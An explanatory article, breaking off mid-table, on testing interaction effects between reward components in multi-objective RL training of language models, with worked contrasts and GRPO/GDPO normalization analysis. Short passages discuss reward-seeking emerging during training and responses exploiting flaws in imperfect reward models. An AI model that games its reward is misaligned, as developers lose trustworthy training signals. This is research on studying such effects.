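# Testing for interaction effects between reward components in multi-objective alignment training

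## What it means for two rewards to interact

Developers often train a language model on several reward signals at once, such as rewards for correct answers, honesty, declining harmful requests and brevity. Two rewards interact when the effect of one on the finished model depends on whether the other was also part of the training. Their combined effect is then larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians have designed experiments to test for interactions since the 1920s, when the question came up in field trials of crops, and the arithmetic carries over to rewards almost unchanged. The cost of an observation differs, because each one requires a complete training run rather than a plot of land.

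### How rewards train a model

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already produce text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. The training objective also includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the starting model. Without that penalty, the model can become less fluent or settle on responses that score well but aren't good. The scoring procedure may be a rule, such as checking the final answer against the known one, or a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer.

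One score rarely covers everything a developer wants. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give the example of a model that should be correct, concise, clear and safe. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, add coherence and gender bias. Developers therefore compute several scores, called reward components. In late 2026, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues wrote in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that reinforcement learning for language models "now routinely optimizes several rewards at once".

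Most training algorithms need a single number for each response. Turning the components into that number is called scalarization. Lu and Jiang define it as any function from a response's list of rewards to one score, but in practice it is usually a weighted sum, w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ..., with weights chosen by the developer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. For models that use software tools, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) added a safety score between 0 and 3 to a format score between 0 and 2, then subtracted a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words).

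Much of the work on combined rewards uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses and converts the reward r_i of each one into an advantage, which measures how much better that response scored than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a maths question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, by amounts that depend on these advantages. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update. When there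 are several reward components, the usual practice, according to Liu and colleagues, is to add them up first and use the sum as r_i.

### The interaction contrast

Anyone testing two rewards, A and B, has to distinguish them from the outcome metric, the held-out measure used to compare the trained models. For example, reward B might measure response length, while the outcome metric is the share of unseen questions a model answers correctly.

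Two rewards, A and B, can be switched on or off in four combinations. Each combination and the training runs made with it form a cell. The runs in a cell, called replicates, differ only in the training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as which responses the model samples. The cell mean is the average of the outcome metric over these runs. M10 is the cell mean with A on (the first digit) and B off (the second). Any other rewards in the recipe stay on in all four cells.

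Take these cell means, in percent correct on a held-out test:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | M00 = 60 | M01 = 63 |
| A on | M10 = 64 | M11 = 70 |

A simple effect is the change from switching on one reward while the other stays fixed. With B off, A adds M10 − M00 = 4 points. With B on, A adds M11 − M01 = 7. The main effect of A is the average of the two, 5.5 points, which matches neither simple effect. For B, the simple effects are 3 and 6 and the main effect is 4.5. Clinical researchers face the same ambiguity when they test two treatments in one trial, and Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, ask them to state whether they mean a treatment's effect with or without the other. People who train models should likewise state whether they mean a reward's effect with the other reward on or off.

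The interaction contrast puts a number on the disagreement between 4 and 7. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, an introduction written for epidemiologists, start from the joint gain and subtract the two separate gains:

(M11 − M00) − [(M10 − M00) + (M01 − M00)] = 10 − (4 + 3) = +3

This simplifies to M11 − M10 − M01 + M00, which can be regrouped as (M11 − M01) − (M10 − M00). That is the effect of A with B on minus the effect of A with B off, or 7 − 4 = +3, as before. The same regrouping for B gives 6 − 3 = +3. So "the pair achieves more than the sum of its parts" and "A helps more when B is there" are equivalent claims.

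VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer as their example. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been around asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The separate increases add up to 1.40 percentage points and the joint increase is 4.39, so the contrast is +2.99. VanderWeele and Knol call a positive contrast super-additive and a negative one sub-additive. Higher reward scores are better, so a super-additive interaction between rewards is desirable.

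If the effects in the 60/64/63/70 example were additive, M11 would be 60 + 4 + 3 = 67, and the other three cells would stay the same.

| M11 | Joint gain | Sum of separate gains | Effect of A, B off | Effect of A, B on | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | +3, super-additive |
| 67 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0, additive |
| 65 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | −2, sub-additive |

All of this assumes we know the cell means exactly, but a real experiment estimates them from a handful of runs, so a gap of 3 points may be noise. The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. For example, the asbestos figures give a negative one when expressed as ratios of risk.

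### Four claims that sound alike

Papers on combined rewards often call the components "complementary", "mutually reinforcing" or synergistic. These terms can mean any of four claims, each based on a different comparison.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The combination is best | M11 is higher than M10, M01 and M00 |
| Each component contributes | Switching on either reward raises the metric, whether the other is off or on |
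| The components do not conflict | Training on both does not improve one objective at the expense of the other |
| The components are super-additive | M11 − M10 − M01 + M00 is above zero |

Checking for conflict requires at least two outcome metrics, one for each objective. Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference when training improves some objectives while others degrade. They tried nine scalarization methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and under nearly all of them accuracy fell from its peak while responses grew shorter and clearer. On the similar Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had that problem. Cross-objective interference differs from a negative interaction contrast, which can occur while every objective improves.

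An invented case has exactly that pattern. Let A be a correctness reward and B an honesty reward, and score the models on both qualities:

| Outcome metric | M00 | M10 | M01 | M11 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, % | 60 | 64 | 63 | 65 | −2 |
| Honest answers, % | 50 | 52 | 58 | 59 | −1 |

The combination scores best on both metrics. Each reward raises both metrics, whether used alone or added to the other, and neither objective gets worse as the other improves. The pair is still sub-additive on both metrics. If the M11 values were 67 and 60, the pair would be exactly additive, and the other three claims would still be true.

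It works the other way round as well:

| Outcome metric | M00 | M10 | M01 | M11 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, % | 60 | 55 | 56 | 58 | +7 |

Here each reward does harm by itself (−5 and −4), and the two together do less harm (−2) than the sum of their separate effects (−9). The interaction is super-additive, but the best choice is still to use neither reward.

Published numbers show the same slippage. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) trained a Llama model to translate sentences into formal commands or queries. One reward paid for using the right building blocks and another for arranging them in the right structure. Exact-match accuracy on two hard tests, CFQ-MCD3 and SCAN-length, came out as follows, with the contrasts worked out from the published scores:

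| Test | Starting model | Blocks only | Structure only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ-MCD3 | 77.42 | 81.60 | 82.73 | 83.44 | −3.47 |
| SCAN-length | 11.88 | 20.97 | 22.13 | 23.44 | −7.78 |

The paper concludes that the two rewards provide complementary information. That is fair if it means that both are worth having, since the pair beats either one alone. It would be wrong on these figures as a claim of super-additivity, because the separate gains on SCAN-length add up to 19.34 points and the joint gain is 11.56. However, the starting model had been through no reinforcement learning, so each separate gain includes whatever such training does regardless of the reward. That shared effect counts twice in the sum but only once in the joint gain, which lowers the contrast (the joint gain minus the sum). For the CFQ-MCD3 result to be additive, a baseline that included the shared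 effect would have had to score 80.89 instead of 77.42.

Two components can also be super-additive on one metric but not on another. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) credits "strong synergy" to two parts of a training method. These are parts of the algorithm rather than rewards, but the arithmetic is the same. With neither part, only the first, only the second, and both, completeness was 59.63%, 63.62%, 90.16% and 93.37%, a contrast of −0.78 percentage points. Accuracy was 62.48%, 61.22%, 72.81% and 74.62%, a contrast of +3.07 points. Of these two metrics, only accuracy shows synergy, and it is also the one that the first part lowered when used alone.

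The evidence for interaction is often a leave-one-out ablation, which compares the full reward with versions that lack one component. *ProRL* (2026), on recommender systems, found that scores fell when any of its three rewards was removed, and took this to suggest that they were "mutually reinforcing". *Clarify or Answer* (2026) took similar drops as proof that its rewards were "complementary and jointly necessary". Such drops support the claim that each component contributes to the full mixture, but they cannot show whether the rewards are super-additive, because with two rewards the ablation includes M11, M10 and M01 but not M00.

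*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) kept a correctness reward on throughout and added two rewards for the quality of the reasoning. Average accuracy on one model was 52.1 with both added rewards, and 50.3 and 50.2 with only one of them. Adding either one improved on correctness alone, but the score for correctness alone is missing. If it was above 48.4, the two added rewards were super-additive; if it was below 48.4, they were sub-additive. Knowing that each reward helped and that the combination scored highest isn't enough to tell which.

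### Why the answer matters

If the contrast is zero, one team can test A, another can test B, and the sum of the two effects predicts the effect of using both. Medical trials use this, including one described by Kahan and colleagues that gave patients a fish-oil compound, aspirin, both or neither to prevent growths in the bowel. The analysis compared everyone on the compound with everyone off it, then did the same for aspirin. Each patient therefore counted in both comparisons, but this approach assumes that the treatments do not interact. Suppose instead that two rewards do interact, and a model scores 60 with neither, 64 with A, 63 with B and 70 with both. A team that tested B alone would find a gain of 3 points and might shelve it, although B adds 6 points to a model that already has A.

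A zero contrast means that A has the same effect whether B is on or off. The best weight for A may still change when the weight on B is doubled, so a zero contrast is some reason to tune the weights separately, but it doesn't guarantee that doing so will work.

Interactions also matter when deciding whether to drop a component. Dropping B from the full reward loses M11 − M10, and a test of B by itself gives that number only if the effects are additive. Mistakes are most likely when dropping several components. The loss from removing A, plus the loss from removing B, minus the loss from removing both, equals the interaction contrast. Suppose M00, M10, M01 and M11 are 60, 69, 69 and 70, so that the contrast is −8. Removing either reward lowers the score by 1 point and looks harmless. Removing both lowers it by 10, because either reward alone provides 9 of the 10 points gained by using both.

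Removing a group of rewards together can do a lot of damage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run with every auxiliary reward removed and only a score for the final answer left. The model fell into calling its tools over and over, and the run ended at around step 600. Testing whether those auxiliary rewards were stand-ins for one another would require runs that remove them one at a time and in groups.

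Whether a reward is safe to drop also depends on the metric. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) removed five rewards in turn from the training of a tool-using model, and removing the reward for well-chosen arguments lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised it on another. DeepSeek-AI kept a reward for sticking to one language even though it slightly lowered performance, because people found the output easier to read. An interaction contrast is also specific to one outcome metric, so a pair of rewards can be super-additive for accuracy and sub-additive for honesty in the same four cells.

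## How rewards come to interact during training

When a training step is small enough, the combined effect of two rewards is almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Interactions build up as the model moves away from its starting point. Some training algorithms and reward formulas also add interactions, which can appear from the first step.

### Why small steps add up

Lu and Jiang worked out what one small step does to each objective. Their step maximizes the average combined score s, minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, divided by a step size η. The solution multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(η·s(y)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For small η, the average of an objective r_m then changes by

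change in r_m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s)

The covariance, Cov, is the average of (r_m − its mean) × (s − its mean) over the model's responses to a prompt. It is positive when responses with a high combined score s also tend to do well on objective m. Lu and Jiang average it over prompts and call the result the local covariance law. The proof only requires r_m to be bounded, so r_m can be replaced by a bounded outcome metric that none of the rewards measure.

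For a weighted sum, s = w1·r1 + w2·r2, the covariance is itself a sum:

Cov(m, s) = w1·Cov(m, r1) + w2·Cov(m, r2)

So the effect of the pair is the sum of the separate effects, and the interaction contrast is zero up to terms in η².

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and half are short, and that 40% of the short answers and 60% of the long ones are correct. Accuracy then has a covariance of 0.25 with a correctness reward and −0.05 with a brevity reward. With η = 0.1 and both weights at 1, the correctness reward raises accuracy by 0.025 and the brevity reward lowers it by 0.005, for a combined gain of 0.020. If the developer raises the brevity weight to 6, the brevity effect outweighs the correctness effect and accuracy falls by 0.005, but this change is still the sum of the two separate effects.

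These covariances depend on the current model, which changes with each training step. After a few hundred steps, the covariance between accuracy and brevity may be quite different, partly because training on the correctness reward has changed the model. Lu and Jiang note that the sign of a covariance can flip during training, so an update that helped an objective early on can hurt it later.

### What larger movement adds

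To get the size of the interaction, it helps to look at the end point of training instead of one step. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the usual objective of maximizing average reward minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model for that objective has a known formula. With two weighted rewards it is

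p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp((w1·r1(y) + w2·r2(y)) / β) / Z

where p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of response y, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The exponential of a sum is a product. If one reward multiplies the odds of a response by 3 and the other does too, a response that earns both gets a factor of 9. The scores add, but the probabilities multiply.

Let M(w1, w2) be the average outcome under this model. Differentiating once gives the covariance law again, now at any point along the way:

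∂M/∂w1 = Cov(m, r1) / β

Differentiating that with respect to the other weight shows how the second reward changes the effect of the first:

∂²M/∂w1∂w2 = E[(m − mean m)(r1 − mean r1)(r2 − mean r2)] / β²

Here E is the average over the responses of the model with weights w1 and w2. This average of a triple product is the third joint central moment of m, r1 and r2. It is positive when the outcome is better than average for responses that score high on both rewards or low on both, and worse than average for responses that score high on one and low on the other. The interaction contrast adds up this quantity over all the weights between "off" and "on":

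M11 − M10 − M01 + M00 = ∫∫ (∂²M/∂w1∂w2) dw1 dw2

with each weight running from 0 to its full value. The β² matters in practice. Halving the penalty roughly doubles the separate effects while movement is small, but it roughly quadruples the interaction.

A toy case makes this concrete. A response can have two features, each present half the time and independent of the other. Reward A pays for the first feature and reward B for the second, and each raises its own feature from 1/2 to 3/4. The contrast then depends entirely on how the outcome metric uses the two features:

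| A response succeeds if it has | M00 | M10 | M01 | M11 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both features | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 9/16 | +1/16 |
| either feature | 3/4 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 15/16 | −1/16 |

The first row applies to a software tool call that needs both the right tool name and the right arguments. The second row applies to a problem that either of two methods can solve, so a model that has learned one method gains less from learning the other. If the metric were the average of the two features, the contrast would be zero.

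The integral gives the same answers. When success needs both features, the triple product averages p(1 − p)·q(1 − q), where p and q are the current shares of responses with each feature. Adding it up over the weights gives the rise in one feature times the rise in the other, 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. When either feature is enough, the sign reverses. (In the first row each reward multiplies success by 1.5, so the effects would be additive on a log scale.)

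If each reward raises its feature only from 0.50 to 0.51 and success needs both features, the separate gains are 0.005 each and the joint gain is 0.0101. The contrast is then 0.0001, or 1% of the summed separate gains, compared with 25% in the table. A short training experiment could therefore make two rewards look additive even if they would interact strongly in a full run.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the ideal model's gain without training anything. The method samples responses from the reference model, scores them, and weights each by exp(reward/β). Reweighting one set of samples four ways would give, at best, a rough advance estimate of all four cells. If training favours responses that the reference model almost never produces, a modest sample won't contain them. Real algorithms also fall short of the ideal. In tests on safety and summarization, GRPO and two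 other common training methods earned substantially less reward than the formula allows for the same KL divergence. Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a change learned on one prompt can affect its responses to others.

### Two rewards for one habit

It would be natural to guess that two rewards for the same thing are redundant, and so sub-additive. Whether they are depends on how common the behaviour was to begin with. Lu and Jiang work through a case with only two possible responses, in which every step changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of one of them by η times the difference between their scores. Log-odds add, but probabilities don't. Suppose that two rewards both favour some habit, and each multiplies its odds by 3:

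| Habit at the start | With one reward | With both | Contrast, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% | +3.5 |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | +10 |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | −10 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% | −4.1 |

The rewards are the same in every row. When a habit is rare, the first reward makes it more common, and the second reward then acts on that larger base. When a habit is already common, its probability is close to the maximum, so the second reward can add little. In the third-moment formula, the triple product for a habit with probability p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it.

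When a behavior scores well under several rewards, each of them reinforces it, whether or not the developer wanted it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, asks why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes. Apollo Research tested the framework on different models and training pipelines.

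*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reasoning about how to earn reward over habits that earn it without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, 1,000 updates in a single environment reinforce a trick that works only there 1,000 times. If the updates are split evenly across ten environments, that trick is reinforced only 100 times, while a habit that earns reward in all ten is still reinforced 1,000 times. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it dominated, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting probability. Environments are not reward components, and the toy model is not about interaction contrasts, but the arithmetic of the table still applies. If two rewards both happen to favour a rare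 habit, runs with one reward at a time will understate how far it spreads when both are on.

Imperfect rewards can interact for the opposite reason, because they favour different bad habits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare training on an ideal reward with training on a flawed one, and find that the shortfall grows exponentially with the size of the flaw and with the inverse of the penalty β. They also prove that averaging many reward models brings the result close to the ideal if their errors are unbiased, but averaging does not remove an error that the models share. Two rewards with different flaws may therefore well be super-additive for true quality, since a response that exploits a weakness in one earns no extra reward from the other.

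### What the optimizer contributes

The covariance law uses the summed reward without rescaling it. GRPO first divides the summed reward by its standard deviation within the group, so the effect of reward A depends on whether reward B is on.

Suppose rewards A and B are uncorrelated and each has standard deviation σ. When training uses A alone, GRPO divides A's deviations from the group mean by σ. When it uses the sum of A and B, GRPO divides by the sum's standard deviation, √2·σ, so each reward's contribution to the advantage shrinks to 1/√2, or about 71%, of what it would be alone. This factor is 1/2 if the rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if their correlation is −0.5.

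Normalizing the combined reward means that the effects of small steps no longer add. Suppose that over a short stretch of training each reward alone would raise the outcome metric by 1 point. Together they raise it by about 2/√2 = 1.41 points, for a contrast of −0.59, even if the rewards are unrelated. If each alone would lower the metric by 1 point, the pair lowers it by 1.41 and the contrast is +0.59. In a long run that levels off, the weaker combined effect may only delay the same final result. Holding the normalization fixed across the four cells would avoid the problem.

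Dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation weakens a component with a small spread more than one with a large spread. Liu and colleagues trained models to use software tools with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. If the standard deviations within a group were 2 and 0.4, and the rewards were uncorrelated, the sum would have a standard deviation of 2.04. Correctness would then keep 98% of the weight it has when used alone, and format only 20%. An experimenter who saw the format reward work well alone but poorly in the mixture might conclude that the two goals conflict, when the division caused the difference.

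Summing rewards before normalizing them also loses information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses per question and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so that a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (They use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1; dividing by G would give −1 and +1.) When the other response fails both rewards, a response that satisfies both therefore gets no more reinforcement than a response that satisfies only one.

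Continuous rewards have a related problem. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captioning, proves that with three or more responses in a group, GRPO cannot distinguish between reward combinations with the same sum. A caption scoring 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for completeness gets the same advantage as one scoring 0.3 and 0.9 if the other captions in the group are the same.

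As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), which normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO finally normalizes the summed advantages over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

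The final normalization brings the dilution back. Two uncorrelated advantages, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a sum with a standard deviation of √2, and dividing by √2 leaves each component at about 71% of its original size. GDPO puts the components on the same scale and distinguishes more reward combinations, but it doesn't make the components additive. Omitting the final normalization sometimes caused training to fail.

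Liu and colleagues ran the tool-use training five times per method and reported the average scores on a standard test:

| Model | Training | Accuracy, % | Correct format, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

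GRPO without the division only subtracts the mean, so switching on B leaves A's contribution unchanged, as additivity at each step requires. It also failed completely to teach the format. These runs all used both rewards, so they give no interaction contrast. They do show that the same two rewards on the same data can end at 0% or 81% correct format depending on the normalization, so a contrast measured with one algorithm may not hold for another. The half-point gap in format on the larger model is too small to mean much without a measure of spread.

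The interaction between rewards can also change during training. On maths problems, Liu and colleagues paired a correctness reward with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. A small model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped at first. Once every response in a group is short enough, they all receive the same length reward, which then no longer affects the advantage, so later updates depend on correctness. With GDPO, correctness recovered and kept rising. With GRPO, it recovered less and began to decline after about 400 steps. An interaction contrast measured at step 100 would therefore have described a different situation from one measured at step 500.

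### Rewards that refer to one another

Some reward formulas build the dependence in on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model ran over the limit. They then tried a gate, which pays the length reward only if the answer is also correct. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the gate changed the results as follows:

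| Training | Accuracy, plain length reward | Accuracy, gated | Over the limit, plain | Over the limit, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The model had scored 55.4% before this training, so only GDPO with the gate ended above the starting point.

With 0/1 rewards, gating brevity on correctness means multiplying the two rewards, so the combined score is r_correct + r_correct·r_length. In the example where 40% of short answers and 60% of long ones were correct, accuracy had a covariance of −0.05 with plain brevity. Its covariance with gated brevity is +0.10, because only correct answers can receive that reward. For a step of η = 0.1, correctness alone raises accuracy by 0.025 and plain brevity alone lowers it by 0.005, but correctness with gated brevity raises it by 0.035. The contrast is therefore +0.015 from the first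 step. If the "brevity alone" run also uses the gated version, accuracy rises by 0.010 in that run and the contrast is zero. Anyone who reports an interaction for a gated reward needs to state which version the single-reward run used, because the gated version already depends on correctness.

A gate can also depend on something that no reward measures directly. Ye and colleagues reward captions for correctness, completeness and good writing. A model can raise its completeness score by writing too much, or its correctness score by writing too little, so they set the writing reward to zero whenever a caption is too long or too short compared with a reference caption. They preferred this to a penalty that grows with the difference in length, because such a penalty could push the model towards the reference length too early in training. With this gate, the completeness reward can lead the model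 to write captions that exceed the upper limit and so lose the writing reward.

Some developers multiply all the components together. In *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smart-home assistant to use what it remembers about a household. Several checks cover the format, the handling of memories and other requirements. Failing any one sets the whole reward to zero, so the assistant can't make up for controlling the wrong device by getting the format right.

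The effect of a product of rewards on the interaction depends on how many points the product gives. In the toy case where success needs both features, a sum of rewards gave cells of 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 and 9/16, for a contrast of +1/16. If the last cell instead uses a product that gives 2 points for having both features, which is the sum's maximum, M11 rises to 3/4 and the contrast to +1/4. If the product gives only 1 point, M11 is 1/2 and the contrast is zero.

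Multiplying rewards also makes successes rare. If a response passes each of four independent checks half the time, it passes all four one time in 16. A group of eight responses has no successes about 60% of the time, and GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. With a single check, all eight fail less than 1% of the time. The ideal-model formula doesn't capture this, because it assumes that training finds the best responses however rare they are.

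Even without a gate, a reward can be harmful alone but useful when combined with others. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model's consistency to indicate whether it is right. The model answers each question several times. For a correct answer, the calibration reward is the share of the other answers that agree with it. For a wrong answer, it is the share that disagree. Correct answers should then cluster and wrong ones scatter.

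Suppose a model gives eight different answers to a hard question, and only one is right. Because no two answers match, the calibration reward is 0 for the right answer and 1 for each wrong one. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage of −2.65 for the right answer and +0.38 for each wrong one, so the update makes the only right answer less likely. Yu and colleagues conclude more generally that when accuracy is low, the calibration reward alone favours varied and mostly wrong responses.

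Adding a correctness reward can reverse the advantages, depending on the calibration reward's weight. With the calibration reward at half weight, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0.5, so their advantages become +2.65 and −0.38. At equal weight, every answer earns 1 and the group contributes nothing. With c correct answers out of eight, and all the wrong ones different, the right answers earn more than the wrong ones as long as the calibration weight is below 7/(8 − c). That limit is 1 for a single correct answer and 1.75 for four. Yu and colleagues raise the calibration weight during training from below the correctness weight to above it, which fits this pattern.

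Yu and colleagues' main results cover three of the four cells. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, a Llama model got 18.8% right before training, 30.8% after training on correctness alone and 27.0% after training with both rewards. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.29, 0.26 and 0.10 respectively. Adding the calibration reward therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points but made calibration much better. For the fourth cell, they report that training on the calibration reward alone can make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones while accuracy stagnates or falls. The sign of the interaction depends on whether accuracy falls, and how far. Taking the untrained model as the baseline, the two rewards are sub-additive for accuracy if the calibration reward alone leaves the model at 18.8%, and super-additive if it pushes the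 model below 15.0%.

### When one objective falls

Cross-objective interference is the best-studied symptom of combined rewards. Lu and Jiang trained three small models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, using nine existing ways of combining rewards and one of their own. They counted a run as showing interference if an objective dropped from its peak by more than a noise threshold and 15% of its range while another objective improved. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was always the objective that fell. With GRPO as the training algorithm, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, all but one on the same two models.

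Accuracy fell on all the larger models tested except Qwen3-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.51 under one method. Performance dropped similarly on other tasks. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

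None of these drops is a negative interaction by itself. Suppose a model scores 60 on accuracy with neither reward, 66 with a correctness reward, 50 with a brevity reward and 56 with both. Joint training lowers accuracy by 4 points, but the interaction contrast is 56 − 66 − 50 + 60 = 0, because the brevity reward lowers accuracy by 10 points with or without the correctness reward. An objective can also fall because reinforcement learning becomes unstable over long runs, which can happen with a single reward, so single-reward runs are needed to tell these explanations apart.

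For one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lu and Jiang did train on each reward alone. Final accuracy on the maths test, averaged over three seeds, was:

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 ± 0.017 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 ± 0.011 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| All three, weighted sum | 0.359 ± 0.050 |

Between steps 20 and 40, accuracy was similar in runs trained on accuracy alone (0.51) and runs trained jointly on accuracy, clarity and conciseness (0.47). It then fell 0.059 from its peak in the accuracy-only runs and 0.141 in the joint runs. Lu and Jiang conclude that most of the drop comes from training on several objectives together, and the comparison supports that. It shows that adding clarity and conciseness rewards to an accuracy reward lowers accuracy, but not whether it does more harm than those two rewards do on their own.

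The published figures allow a rough estimate of the interaction. The untrained model scored about 0.02. Training on each reward separately produced gains of 0.515, 0.114 and −0.02, which add up to 0.61, while training on all three together produced a gain of only 0.34. The shortfall of 0.27 is large compared with the spread between seeds and suggests sub-additivity. However, the baseline went through no reinforcement learning, so the sum counts the shared effect of such training three times, while the joint gain counts it once. The shortfall would disappear if a run with an uninformative reward scored 0.155. That seems unlikely, because clarity alone scored lower, but nobody has done such a run.

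Some of the shortfall may come from weighting. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, monitors the covariance between each reward and the training signal, and raises a reward's weight when that covariance drops below a target. At the highest target they tried, the accuracy reward ended up with 74% of the total weight. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, which closed less than half of the gap with the accuracy-only runs, and conciseness fell somewhat.

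The covariance law explains only part of the results. It fit those from an instruction-following test, where helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts and ended slightly lower than it began. On the maths problems, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the law describes only one step at a time. They suggest that the model also matters, because training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives if the model gives the best response very little probability or if the updates for different tokens cancel out. Their analysis depends on a strong assumption about how those updates line up, but it would help explain why the same recipe degraded the Qwen2.5 models and left Qwen3 mostly unharmed.

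The shortfall of 0.27 also combines the three pairwise interactions with any three-way interaction. Conciseness might be undermining accuracy while clarity is harmless, or the two might do harm only in combination. Distinguishing these cases would require training runs that use only two of the three rewards at a time.

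## Which reward combinations to train

Three rewards can be switched on or off in eight combinations. Lu and Jiang's experiment left out the three combinations with exactly two rewards on, so it could not show which rewards caused the shortfall. Any design that skips combinations leaves some effects that the experiment can't tell apart, and an experimenter can work out which ones beforehand.

### Eight cells, eight unknowns

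With three rewards, M000 is the baseline without A, B or C, M100 is the cell with A alone, and M111 is the cell with all three. The full reward's score breaks down as follows:

M111 = M000 + e_A + e_B + e_C + e_AB + e_AC + e_BC + e_ABC

Here e_A is the solo effect of A, M100 − M000, measured with the other two rewards off. The pairwise term e_AB is the interaction contrast of A and B with C off, M110 − M100 − M010 + M000. The three-way term e_ABC is how much that contrast changes when C is on. The formula for any other cell omits every term that involves a reward that is off, so M110 = M000 + e_A + e_B + e_AB.

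Suppose a developer adds a third reward to the earlier example of 60, 64, 63 and 70:

| | M000 | M100 | M010 | M001 | M110 | M101 | M011 | M111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, % | 60 | 64 | 63 | 62 | 70 | 65 | 63 | 70 |

The solo effects are 4, 3 and 2. The pairwise terms are +3 for A and B, −1 for A and C, and −2 for B and C, and the three-way term is +1. Together with the baseline that makes eight unknowns, and it takes eight cells to find them all. Smaller designs give some of the terms, or sums of them:

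| Design | Cells | Effects it gives |
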